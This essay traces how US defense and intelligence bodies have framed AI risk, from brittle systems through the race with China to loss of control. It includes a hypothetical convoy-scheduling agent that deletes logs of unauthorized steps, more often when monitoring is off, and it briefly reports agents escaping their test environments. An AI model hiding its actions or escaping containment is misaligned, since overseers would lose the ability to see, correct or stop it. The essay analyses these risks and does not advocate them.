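# How Defense and Intelligence Institutions Have Framed the Risks of AI, from Brittle Systems to Loss of Control

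## The institutions and the four ways they describe AI risk

Defense and intelligence institutions buy artificial intelligence (AI), use it and face opponents who have it. Since the US Department of Defense issued its first rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, they have also had to explain what could go wrong. They describe four kinds of risk. AI systems may fail in the field. A rival state may deploy better ones first. Hostile people may use AI to hack or to build weapons. Finally, AI systems may act outside human direction, in ways that people cannot reliably stop.

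These descriptions compete because each implies a different culprit and supports a different claim to funding. Most of the public record is American and centers on the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Britain and China are useful comparisons. It is still unclear whether the descriptions have driven decisions or mostly justified what officials already wanted to do.

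### What a frame does inside a bureaucracy

Scholars of communication call such a description a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what would fix it. What the description leaves out can matter as much. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When one program was described as one that would "save 200," 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent when the same program was described as one under which 400 would die.

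Inside a government department, the consequences are more mundane and probably longer lasting. If officials describe a danger as an engineering fault, it goes to the people who test equipment, who want a failure they can reproduce, and the testing budget pays for the work. If officials describe the same danger as sabotage, it goes to counterintelligence officers, who act on thinner evidence and have a different budget. A danger that fits no existing description tends to have no office responsible for it and no funding.

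The best-documented case comes from nuclear planning. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), a history of how the US military estimated the damage from its own weapons, Eden found that planners predicted blast very well and hardly predicted fire at all. The Air Force had a doctrine of precision bombing, and blast was the kind of damage that mattered for hitting a chosen target, so the Air Force built up expertise in blast. *Response to My Critics* (Eden 2006) recounts a briefing on the war plan at which someone asked, "How many people do you kill?" The briefer answered that the subject was counter-military operations, and carried on.

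A reviewer of *Whole World on Fire* objected in Physics Today that nobody had a reliable way to compute mass fires until the 1980s, so planners may have just used the numbers they had. That explains the first four decades well, but it explains less well why the Pentagon still decided not to rethink fire damage in 1992, when the methods existed. The same two explanations come up repeatedly with AI, where an institution may ignore a danger because of how it sees the world or because it can't yet measure the danger.

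### The four frames

Brittleness is the tendency of an AI system that works in testing to fail when conditions differ from its training data or when an opponent interferes. The fault lies with whoever built, tested or approved the system. The evidence is a failure, ideally one that engineers can repeat. The remedy is better test and evaluation, which checks that a system performs as required before and after the military fields it. Such failures predate modern AI. Slayton (2020), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how the Patriot air defense system, designed to run for a few hours at a time, ran for days without a restart in the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error that had not shown up in short runs caused it to miss a missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software fix arrived the next day.

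An opponent can also cause the failure on purpose. In the late 1960s, US forces dropped sensors into the jungle to detect North Vietnamese supply columns, and the North Vietnamese fooled them with empty trucks and with animals whose urine set off the ammonia detectors. This still counts as brittleness because the weakness is in one's own system.

Under the race frame, the main danger is that a rival state fields AI first. Supporters blame whoever caused the delay, such as a slow procurement office, a cautious lawyer or a regulator. They look for evidence in the rival's budgets, models and deployments, and they propose more money, faster adoption and limits on what the rival can buy. This frame can conflict with the others because it counts delay as a harm, and testing takes time.

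Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as by hacking or making weapons, and those people are to blame. Evidence can come from actual attacks or from tests of whether a model gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack. The remedies are safeguards in the model, control over who gets access to it, and stronger defenses for the likely targets.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It could happen without anyone intending it. Responsibility would fall on developers who built something they could not direct, and perhaps on the officials who let them build it or who relied on the result. Because a full-scale case might come too late to learn from, those who warn of this risk rely on laboratory experiments and small incidents, and skeptics can reply that neither proves much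 about a full-scale loss of control. The remedies include research on alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend), containment, and, in stronger versions of this view, limits on building such systems at all.

A hypothetical case shows how much the four descriptions can differ. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, schedules supply convoys during a two-week military exercise. On the ninth day, observers notice that it has deleted some of the logs of its decisions.

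| Frame | Likely account of the incident | Finding that would support it | Who answers for it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | The agent clears files when its disk fills up, and no earlier test ran long enough to fill it | Deletions recur when storage runs low and at no other time | Developers and testers | Longer tests and a software fix |
| Race | Teething trouble in a program that a rival is also pursuing | Intelligence that the rival will soon field its own agent | Anyone who halts the program over it | Carry on and repair the fault in service |
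| Misuse | An intruder planted an instruction to cover his tracks | Odd logins, or a hidden command in a message that the agent read | The intruder, and staff who left a way in | Tighter access and a counterintelligence inquiry |
| Loss of control | The agent removed records of steps it had no permission to take | Only those records are missing, and deletions are commoner when monitoring is off | Developers who trained it and commanders who relied on it | Logs the agent cannot reach, alignment research, a pause in wider use |

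A rerun with a bigger disk would settle part of this, but which rerun is done depends on who receives the incident report. A test office that adds storage, sees the deletions stop and ends its investigation will never find out whether the missing records had something in common. The race account is a judgment about how much the incident should count, not an explanation of the deletions, so an official could hold it together with any of the other three.

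### Why "near-term" and "catastrophic" overlap

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, whatever its cause and however soon it might happen. People often divide AI dangers into near-term problems, usually meaning unreliable systems, and catastrophic ones, usually meaning loss of control. This confuses how soon a harm might come with how large it would be.

Nuclear warning is the clearest counterexample. As Slayton notes, the US built its ballistic missile warning computers for weapons that could cross the globe in half an hour. If such a system had a fault like the Patriot's during a crisis, the people reading its output would have minutes to work out that it was wrong. This failure would be brittleness, possible even with old software, and about as catastrophic as any. Conversely, if the invented agent really was hiding its actions, that was a loss of control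 that did little harm, since only a few files were lost.

Misuse and loss of control are also harder to separate than the labels imply, because the same abilities can lead to both. A model that can break into a network for a criminal can also do so without human direction. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the federal government's readiness, lists strategic planning, software engineering and original research among the abilities that make models valuable and that could threaten national security if people misuse them or fail to control them.

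### The bodies involved

The Pentagon's AI office has changed name and rank several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the department's chief information officer. A December 2021 memo replaced it with the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense and led policy on data and AI. In August 2025, another memo moved the CDAO down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the center, saw the move as a signal that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters said it would connect research with deployment.

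By November 2026 the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) traces the name to a September order by President Trump that all federal agencies call AI "super intelligence." The White House presented the term as a commitment to accelerate the technology against America's adversaries, an example of the race frame. Existing AI rules did not change.

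The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds long-shot research for the Pentagon, and its early grants for interactive computing and networks helped lead to the internet. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* groups DARPA with the AI office under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds long-shot research for the spy agencies. It is part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates those agencies and oversees their yearly public assessment of threats. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so AI is both a tool for the agency and something it has to defend.

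Outside advisers supply technical judgment. JASON is a group of academic scientists, many with security clearances, who study questions for the government. Its 2017 report on AI largely set general AI aside. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, has brought together scientists, executives and retired officers to write studies for the Pentagon's leaders.

In Congress, the House and Senate armed services committees write the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Outside defense, a small center in the Commerce Department tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It appears in most of the recent record as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its latest name also includes "Super Intelligence." According to an Associated Press account carried by PBS News, *Staff at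 U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The newest institution is a "Super Intelligence Force," which the president announced in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

### From a concern to a budget line

Institutions usually take up a concern after an advisory study, an incident, or the intelligence agencies' assessment has given it credibility. According to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, the 2026 assessment described AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and warned that adversaries were weaponizing it. Such a statement doesn't require anyone to act, but officials can cite it to support their requests.

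The quickest next step is an order from a senior official. A deputy secretary can create or move an office by memo, as happened with the CDAO, and a president can assign tasks across the government by executive order. In June 2026, amid concern about AI-enabled hacking, Trump ordered agencies to prioritize defending national security systems, the Pentagon's networks and civilian federal networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) names the Secretary of Homeland Security among those responsible. Officials can revoke such orders as quickly as they issue them, and cannot use them to appropriate money.

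Laws take longer to make but last longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows how one statute can combine several frames. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write standards and tests for AI models, which addresses brittleness. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which fits the race frame and also reflects fear of tampering. Section 1512 requires a security policy against threats such as data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) and jailbreaks (tricking a model past its restrictions). The Director of National Intelligence must have DeepSeek removed from intelligence systems, and the NSA must write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states.

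Loss of control receives the least attention. It would fit best in section 1535, which creates an AI Futures Steering Committee for advanced AI. But the Research Service lists the committee's work as strategy, the effects of the technology and resource needs, and does not mention control.

Authorization only permits spending, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. Congress can also use money as leverage. In the same law, it limited funds for a program to link the services' command networks until the secretary of defense delivers a framework for measuring progress. Carrying out the law also requires staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing a congressional audit, that the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February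 2026. Eden found something similar in nuclear planning, where presidential directives formally drove the process but left the military much freedom over the details.

### Calling something a security matter

Political scientists call one especially powerful kind of framing "securitization". An actor presents something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value, and calls for measures outside ordinary politics on that basis. The theory is about how actors persuade people of the threat, and leaves open whether the threat is real. For example, Mahmood (2026) writes in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies' product releases "are now national security events."

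In the theory that *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) describes, such a claim succeeds only when legislatures, the public or other relevant groups accept it and tolerate the unusual measures. Security agencies have an advantage because they can classify the information their audience would need to judge the claim. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). By November the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). There can be sound reasons to keep such findings from attackers, but withholding them also leaves outsiders with one less way to check which frame fits.

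In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most direct study of how AI is framed, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts. They distinguished a logic of threat, with a named enemy and urgent measures, from a logic of risk, with diffuse harms and safety margins. They compared a text by the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the codings in the commission's text and 1.60 percent in the order. Regulation accounted for 3.34 and 20.32 percent, respectively. They infer that an institution's mandate shapes its language.

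That is plausible, but their measure reflects what a document is about as well as how its authors see the world. A report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan body with no military mission, scored 43.7 percent on militarization, four times the commission's figure.

Institutions can also use the same word for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms cluster around "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest term was "robustness" in American texts, "health" in European texts, and "stability" in Chinese texts. The texts they name are mostly civil policy, so the findings are weaker evidence about defense ministries, but they suggest that countries signing a joint declaration on "AI safety" may mean different things by it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National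 Security* (2025) objects that, even within one country, one group can take over another's safety vocabulary.

The two logics map unevenly onto the four frames. Race and misuse involve an enemy, so they suit the language of threat, while brittleness suits the language of risk. Loss of control fits neither well, because it may endanger everyone but there is no foreign government to blame for it. Scientists who warn of it tend to say that humanity is at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on earlier work to explain why such appeals struggle to win support: loyalty to a state is stronger than loyalty to humanity, and a state has rivals to define itself against. They also describe a way around this difficulty. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it would be acting out of rivalry, but the safeguards would also keep the models away from terrorists.

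## To 2017: autonomy as an engineering problem, general AI set aside

The American military funded machines that learn long before it had a policy on them. In 1958 the Navy presented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. According to CNA (2020), The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the device to walk, talk, see, write and reproduce itself. By 1969 researchers had shown that a perceptron could not even learn to tell when exactly one of two inputs was on, and work on learning networks declined for a decade.

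Air defense computers had more lasting influence. Slayton distinguishes machines that mimic human work from machines that work closely with people, and traces much of the second idea to SAGE, an air defense network of the 1950s. A SAGE operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and get its identity, speed and direction. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider developed the idea of close work between people and computers in a 1960 paper. He accepted that machines alone might do the best thinking in the distant future, but expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would do it together. Two years later he was running a Pentagon office that funded computing research. Up to 2017, officials mostly kept to his two assumptions, that general machine intelligence was a long way off and that the problem for now was how well people and machines worked together.

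### The Patriot shootdowns and Directive 3000.09

The Patriot air defense system follows the SAGE model. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. On March 23 a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the system classified the plane as a radar-seeking missile. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after his instruments showed that it had locked onto his aircraft.

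People were formally in charge throughout. The Defense Science Board found in a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance that its operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach makes sense under a barrage of missiles, when nobody has time to check each track, but Iraq fired few missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, concluded that people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, because they stop looking hard and then have only seconds to notice an error.

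In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its stated aim was to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," a term that fits what had happened in 2003. It listed possible causes including human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations.

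The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, but it required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that leaves open how much judgment is appropriate and when a person must exercise it. Developers had to verify the software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. For the more novel weapons, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the weapon before development began and again before fielding. In the directive, "loss of control" refers to unauthorized people taking over a weapon.

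The directive did not require senior review for weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attack under a person's supervision. Air defenses such as the Patriot broadly fit that description. Awkwardly, this meant the kind of system the lesson had come from could skip the most demanding step, though the rules on design and testing still applied. The Pentagon kept the basic structure when it revised the directive in 2023.

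Officials may also have had the simpler motive of reassuring the public. Eric Rosenbach, who had been an assistant secretary of defense and then the Pentagon's chief of staff, discussed the policy at a Harvard forum, recorded in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. He called it an easy decision, because he could barely get Siri to find him a hamburger, let alone trust an algorithm to decide when to kill. He said the department made it policy mostly "to put at ease the people who were very concerned" that it was programming drones to bomb on their own. This is one official's recollection, given some years later, and he did not name the directive. If he was right, the Pentagon wrote down a limit it already intended to keep.

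By 2016 the Defense Science Board was more worried that the Pentagon would adopt autonomy too slowly. Its summer study that year urged the Pentagon to move faster and to prepare for adversaries who would do the same. The board saw trust as the main obstacle, because commanders would not use systems whose behavior they could not predict or direct, and testers did not yet know how to certify software that keeps learning after delivery. As the Federation of American Scientists noted, a second board study that year, on unmanned undersea vehicles, advised that a vehicle able to contact its operators from time to time could have less autonomy and so carry less risk.

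### JASON's case against worrying about general AI

JASON took up general AI directly. Its scientists had worked on automated warfare before, helping to conceive the sensor barrier that the North Vietnamese fooled with empty trucks. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked them to explain recent advances in AI and say whether these had any bearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Stephen Hawking had recently warned that full AI could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat."

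JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy." The word can mean freedom of will, the ability to set one's own goals as people do. It can also mean following a set of rules, perhaps a complicated one, in response to sensor readings, which is closer to "automatic." The report then discusses existing machines, including the Navy's X-47B, an unmanned jet that could take off from a carrier and land on it; the Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned vessel for trailing submarines; and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot whoever gave the wrong one. All of these are autonomous only in the second sense. JASON concluded that they were "not even a small step" toward the first, and that the Pentagon might be confusing the public by talking of "autonomous weapons" at all.

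The scientists wrote that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They attributed these claims to predictions about AGI, a small research area that was better known than its results justified, while the rapid progress was happening elsewhere. They quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found that no machine had lasting goals or intent of its own and that none was likely to have them soon.

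JASON also drew on the history of games. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, a New York Times article suggested that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of something like real intelligence. In 2016, Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. JASON judged that AlphaGo had won by combining neural networks with an enormous search through possible moves, and that this had not required a breakthrough in general thinking.

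None of the elements of the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan to regain a technological edge over its main rivals, depended on AGI. JASON said the Pentagon's spending on AGI research "should be modest" and recommended much more support for AI that augments human abilities.

Showing that drones do not lead to AGI does not show that nothing else will. For that broader claim, JASON relied on the opinion of computer scientists and the absence of current signs of AGI, and one passage in its report weakens even this support. Considering a picture of a street musician, JASON noted that no machine could yet discuss whether a passerby would put money in the tip bag. But it saw "no clear, bright line" between that ability and what neural networks already did, and thought a large enough record of human activity might be all that was needed.

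### The missing "ilities"

JASON worried about a technology that already worked, deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. The scientists found it weak on nearly all of the "ilities", engineers' shorthand for qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability" (how easily an opponent can make a system fail). They thought the weakness came from how the networks operate.

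Each artificial neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If each neuron did nothing more, any stack of layers would reduce to a single layer of the same kind, with the same limitation as the perceptron. So each neuron applies a further step, commonly passing on z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Repeated across many layers, this step lets a network separate patterns that no straight line could divide. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network gives the right answers on examples.

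This makes a network hard to repair. Programmers traced the Patriot's 1991 timing error to a software fault and corrected it. When a network mistakes a tank for a school bus, there is no faulty line of code to correct, because the wrong answer comes from a great many numbers combined. The best image-captioning systems of the time did well on most pictures, but JASON observed that their mistakes were often ones a person would never expect.

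The scientists described engineering fields as moving from craft to commercial trial and error to professional engineering, and placed deep learning early in the second stage. They doubted that existing methods for verifying software would work on it at all. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quoted, they called this problem "a potential roadblock" to military use, especially where a lethal system would raise questions of liability. They wanted the Pentagon to help create a discipline of AI engineering focused on the ilities. DARPA and others later built research programs around much the same list.

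The intelligence agencies had encountered the problem among their analysts. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, told the Harvard forum about a program that searched intercepted communications for signs of military mobilization or terrorism. Analysts would not trust its alerts unless they could see the evidence behind them. Matheny said IARPA was willing to accept worse performance in exchange for an explanation, because better performance would not help if nobody used the tool.

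JASON's advice was not binding. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that officials consider such reports when deciding on research. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called them "often influential" and a reality check for officials. JASON had also seen only part of the field, because its briefings were unclassified and came largely from universities.

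### The premises in 2026

The two senses of autonomy are still worth separating, but a good deal turned out to lie between them. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that choose their own intermediate steps on assignments that would take a person a day or more. Such an agent doesn't pick its own purpose, as JASON's first sense would require, but it isn't following a set of rules either. Some agents have broken out of their test environments, and to do so they needed only a goal and a route to it that the developers hadn't closed off, not free will.

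JASON was right that the drones and sentry guns did not lead toward AGI. General-purpose systems came from companies that trained networks on enormous amounts of text. But JASON's finding was less reassuring for the Pentagon than it seemed in 2017, because the department could later buy those systems and take on whatever risks they carried.

The description of AGI as a small research area was accurate in 2017 but is now badly out of date, since the leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build it. JASON's worst error was to predict that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly." Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) made the same mistake with better arguments. They correctly pointed out that nearly all the recent advances had needed large amounts of labeled training data, which is scarce, and had come in narrow tasks such as recognizing images. Developers then got around the shortage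 by training networks to predict the next word in ordinary text, where the text itself supplies the right answer. The resulting models could do many tasks they had not been specifically trained to do.

Forecasts from about the same time show that many experts shared this misjudgment. AI researchers in a survey discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex predicted, on average, that machines would be capable of original, high-level mathematical research in nearly 50 years. AI systems were producing such research by 2026. The researchers also expected that it would take 80 years for machines to be able to do AI research itself, but AI already does a growing share of that work at the leading companies. People still disagree about whether any current system counts as AGI, but JASON's "no present signs" no longer describes the field.

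The worry about the "ilities", engineering qualities such as reliability and maintainability, has held up best. Researchers can now work out part of what happens inside a network, and developers test their models far more thoroughly than they did in 2017. But they still can't verify a large model the way an engineer verifies flight software, and training that corrects a behavior in one setting often fails to carry over to another.

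In its summary, JASON described self-driving cars as held back less by technology than by policy. But in a later passage, which Motherboard quoted, it predicted at least a decade of hard work before military vehicles could follow the same path, and noted that civilian cars were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions. The slow spread of driverless taxis since then better fits the later passage, which is also where JASON took the ilities seriously.

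### The White House and Belfer reports

Three months before JASON, the Obama White House reached a similar judgment but made a different recommendation. In the October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a government committee described "a broad chasm" between existing AI and general AI, which it did not expect for at least decades. The committee also described the possibility of machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding and control, and concluded that this should have little effect on current policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned about general AI, reprinted the relevant passages in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

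The committee reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It expected work on existing security, privacy and safety problems to build the skills needed for more extreme ones. It also wanted some research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and ways to watch for signs that general AI was approaching.

This argument holds up better today than JASON's because it doesn't require the fears to be foolish, but it does depend on having time. In an interview that MIRI quoted, Obama supposed that general AI might be three or five decades away, if it came at all, and that a later generation would see it coming and "figure it out." Researchers had told the committee to watch for three kinds of milestone: a robot that could do all of a household's cleaning, a single method that could do work previously needing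 several, and learning that transfers from one task to another. By the early 2020s, language models had gone a long way toward the last two, well before any robot managed the first.

The report was mainly about civilian policy. In August 2017 Gregory Allen was still saying publicly that the White House had yet to address AI's military implications, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017). Allen and Taniel Chan had just written *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for IARPA's director published by Harvard's Belfer Center. They wrote that general AI, and especially superintelligence, could "pose a potentially existential threat to humanity," basing this on hypotheses they called "speculative but plausible."

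The Washington Times (2017) opened its report on Allen and Chan's study with the possibility that AI could pose an existential threat. Most of the article concerned rivals and misuse: swarms of cheap explosive drones, robot assassins, driverless car bombs, and false data planted in an opponent's systems. Allen and Chan compared AI with the airplane, which diplomats tried and failed to keep out of war in 1899, and judged that preventing the wider military use of AI was probably impossible. They advised the government to preserve American superiority, promote peaceful uses, and guard against accidents and attacks involving automated systems. In mentioning an existential threat, the study also raised loss of control. The head of an intelligence agency had requested the study, but it did not commit the agency to anything.

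That head was Matheny, who had worked at Oxford before joining IARPA and had co-written the Obama administration's research plan for AI. His public remarks at Harvard were mostly about reliability. He worried less about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, than about "digital Flubber," machines that do the wrong thing because programmers specified the task badly or the sensors fed them errors. A badly specified task is close to what researchers now call an alignment problem, so his example is partly about brittleness and partly about loss of control. He said that before funding a program, IARPA asked under what conditions it would regret having created the technology.

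He worried most about nuclear weapons. He cited Russia's Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation even if a nuclear strike destroyed the Kremlin, and said that in past false alarms a person had looked at the data and decided it made no sense. An audience member then asked what would happen if a computer ran 100 trillion simulations and advised attacking China first. Matheny and Rosenbach both found it hard to imagine an American leader deferring to the computer. The Patriot crews of 2003 did defer to their machine, which is a reason for less confidence, although they had far less time than a president's advisers might have and far less training in doubting intelligence.

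### Why the advisers disagreed

None of these advisers expected AGI soon, so their disagreement was narrower than headlines suggested. They disagreed partly over what an adviser may count as evidence. JASON looked for signs of AGI in current research and found none. Allen and Chan thought a plausible hypothesis was worth including when the possible harm was so large. Their clients were also interested in different time frames. The Pentagon had asked JASON about present-day basic research, while Matheny described IARPA's job as thinking about problems that might become serious in ten years.

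JASON also conflated how soon AGI might arrive with how dangerous it would be. Other groups shared its view on timing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, and a specialist group of the Association for Computing Machinery said it was decades away, if it ever came. Opinion on the danger was much more divided. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Fewer than a third of the 100 replied, and researchers who were already worried may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with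 JASON's description of a field that found such fears uninformed.

The Pentagon had its own reasons to welcome JASON's distinction between automatic weapons and willful machines, which partly answered critics who accused it of building killer robots. The physicist Max Tegmark agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. But he told Motherboard that the urgent problem was an arms race in autonomous weapons, which would spread to terrorists unless countries agreed on a treaty. JASON's distinction did not address this concern, because merely automatic weapons can spread just as easily.

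## 2017 to 2021: rivalry with China becomes the main concern

In 2014 the Pentagon launched the Third Offset Strategy, named after two earlier efforts to make up for an opponent's larger forces with better technology. The first relied on nuclear weapons, and the second on stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and satellite navigation, which helped American forces defeat Iraq's army in 1991. In the third, officials hoped to use robotics and AI to offset Chinese and Russian numbers. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, drove the strategy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank he had previously run, traces the strategy's ideas to a report he co-wrote there on "War in the Robotic Age."

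Under the Third Offset, the United States saw AI as a way to counter its rivals' advantages. By 2021, officials and their advisers described AI itself as a competition that China might win.

### How the race frame took hold

Robert Work saw early on that both sides might feel pushed to automate. Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, recalls in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Work asked at a public forum in 2016 how the United States should respond if it kept people in charge and an opponent built "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly.

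In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven. Drones over Iraq and Syria recorded more video than analysts could watch, so Maven used commercial image recognition to pick out people and vehicles. Jack Shanahan, who later ran the Joint AI Center, led the project. Maven was aimed at the Islamic State, not China, but it showed that the Pentagon could put commercial AI to use within months. It also showed how much the Pentagon needed technology companies. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. Scharre suggests that officials have since been reluctant to talk about AI's risks partly because they fear putting off engineers.

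In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan also included passages on keeping AI safe and controllable, but Americans paid more attention to the date. The date showed ambition and gave officials a reason to spend, but it was weak evidence that China would reach its goal. The *Draft Final Report* (2021) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is typical of how Washington came to read the plan. It described a centrally directed program with timelines and committed leaders, which backed "national champion" companies and took knowledge from abroad by means that included espionage. It also argued that AlphaGo's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. JASON had looked at the same match and seen no breakthrough in general thinking.

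The Pentagon created the Joint AI Center in June 2018 and wrote its first AI strategy the same year. It justified the hurry partly by citing Chinese and Russian investment in military AI, and it proposed "a culture of experimentation and calculated risk taking." Slayton objected that the strategy said almost nothing about the risks of AI itself and discussed AI mainly as a way to reduce risks to troops and civilians. This criticism is slightly harsh, because the Pentagon also said it wanted systems that were "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure," although listing those qualities falls short of working out what might go wrong.

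Officials' language changed quickly. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked for more money for AI but said that if there was an arms race, "we're not yet in it." By 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer, was writing of a "digital arms race with China" and saying that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it."

Politics also encouraged the focus on China. Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* (2019) reported that "China was on every tongue" at a conference the commission held in November 2019, and one analyst told the outlet that "being mean to China" was an easy sell to both parties. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, agreed that there was a competition but thought Washington had framed it badly. She preferred to describe it as a coalition of democracies against an authoritarian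 model, rather than as a contest between two countries.

### The commission and its case for urgency

According to *The Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), Congress created the commission in the 2018 defense authorization act and asked it how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. The commissioners could still have recommended caution, but their assignment was based on the assumption that the country needed more AI.

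According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Work was vice chair. The members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Others came from universities, government, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that serves the intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny, who had warned about "digital Flubber" as head of IARPA, was also a member.

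Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders." The objection has some merit, because the commission recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and four commissioners worked for companies that wanted to be suppliers. But few people outside such companies had deployed AI on a large scale. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the commission's business leaders were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI.

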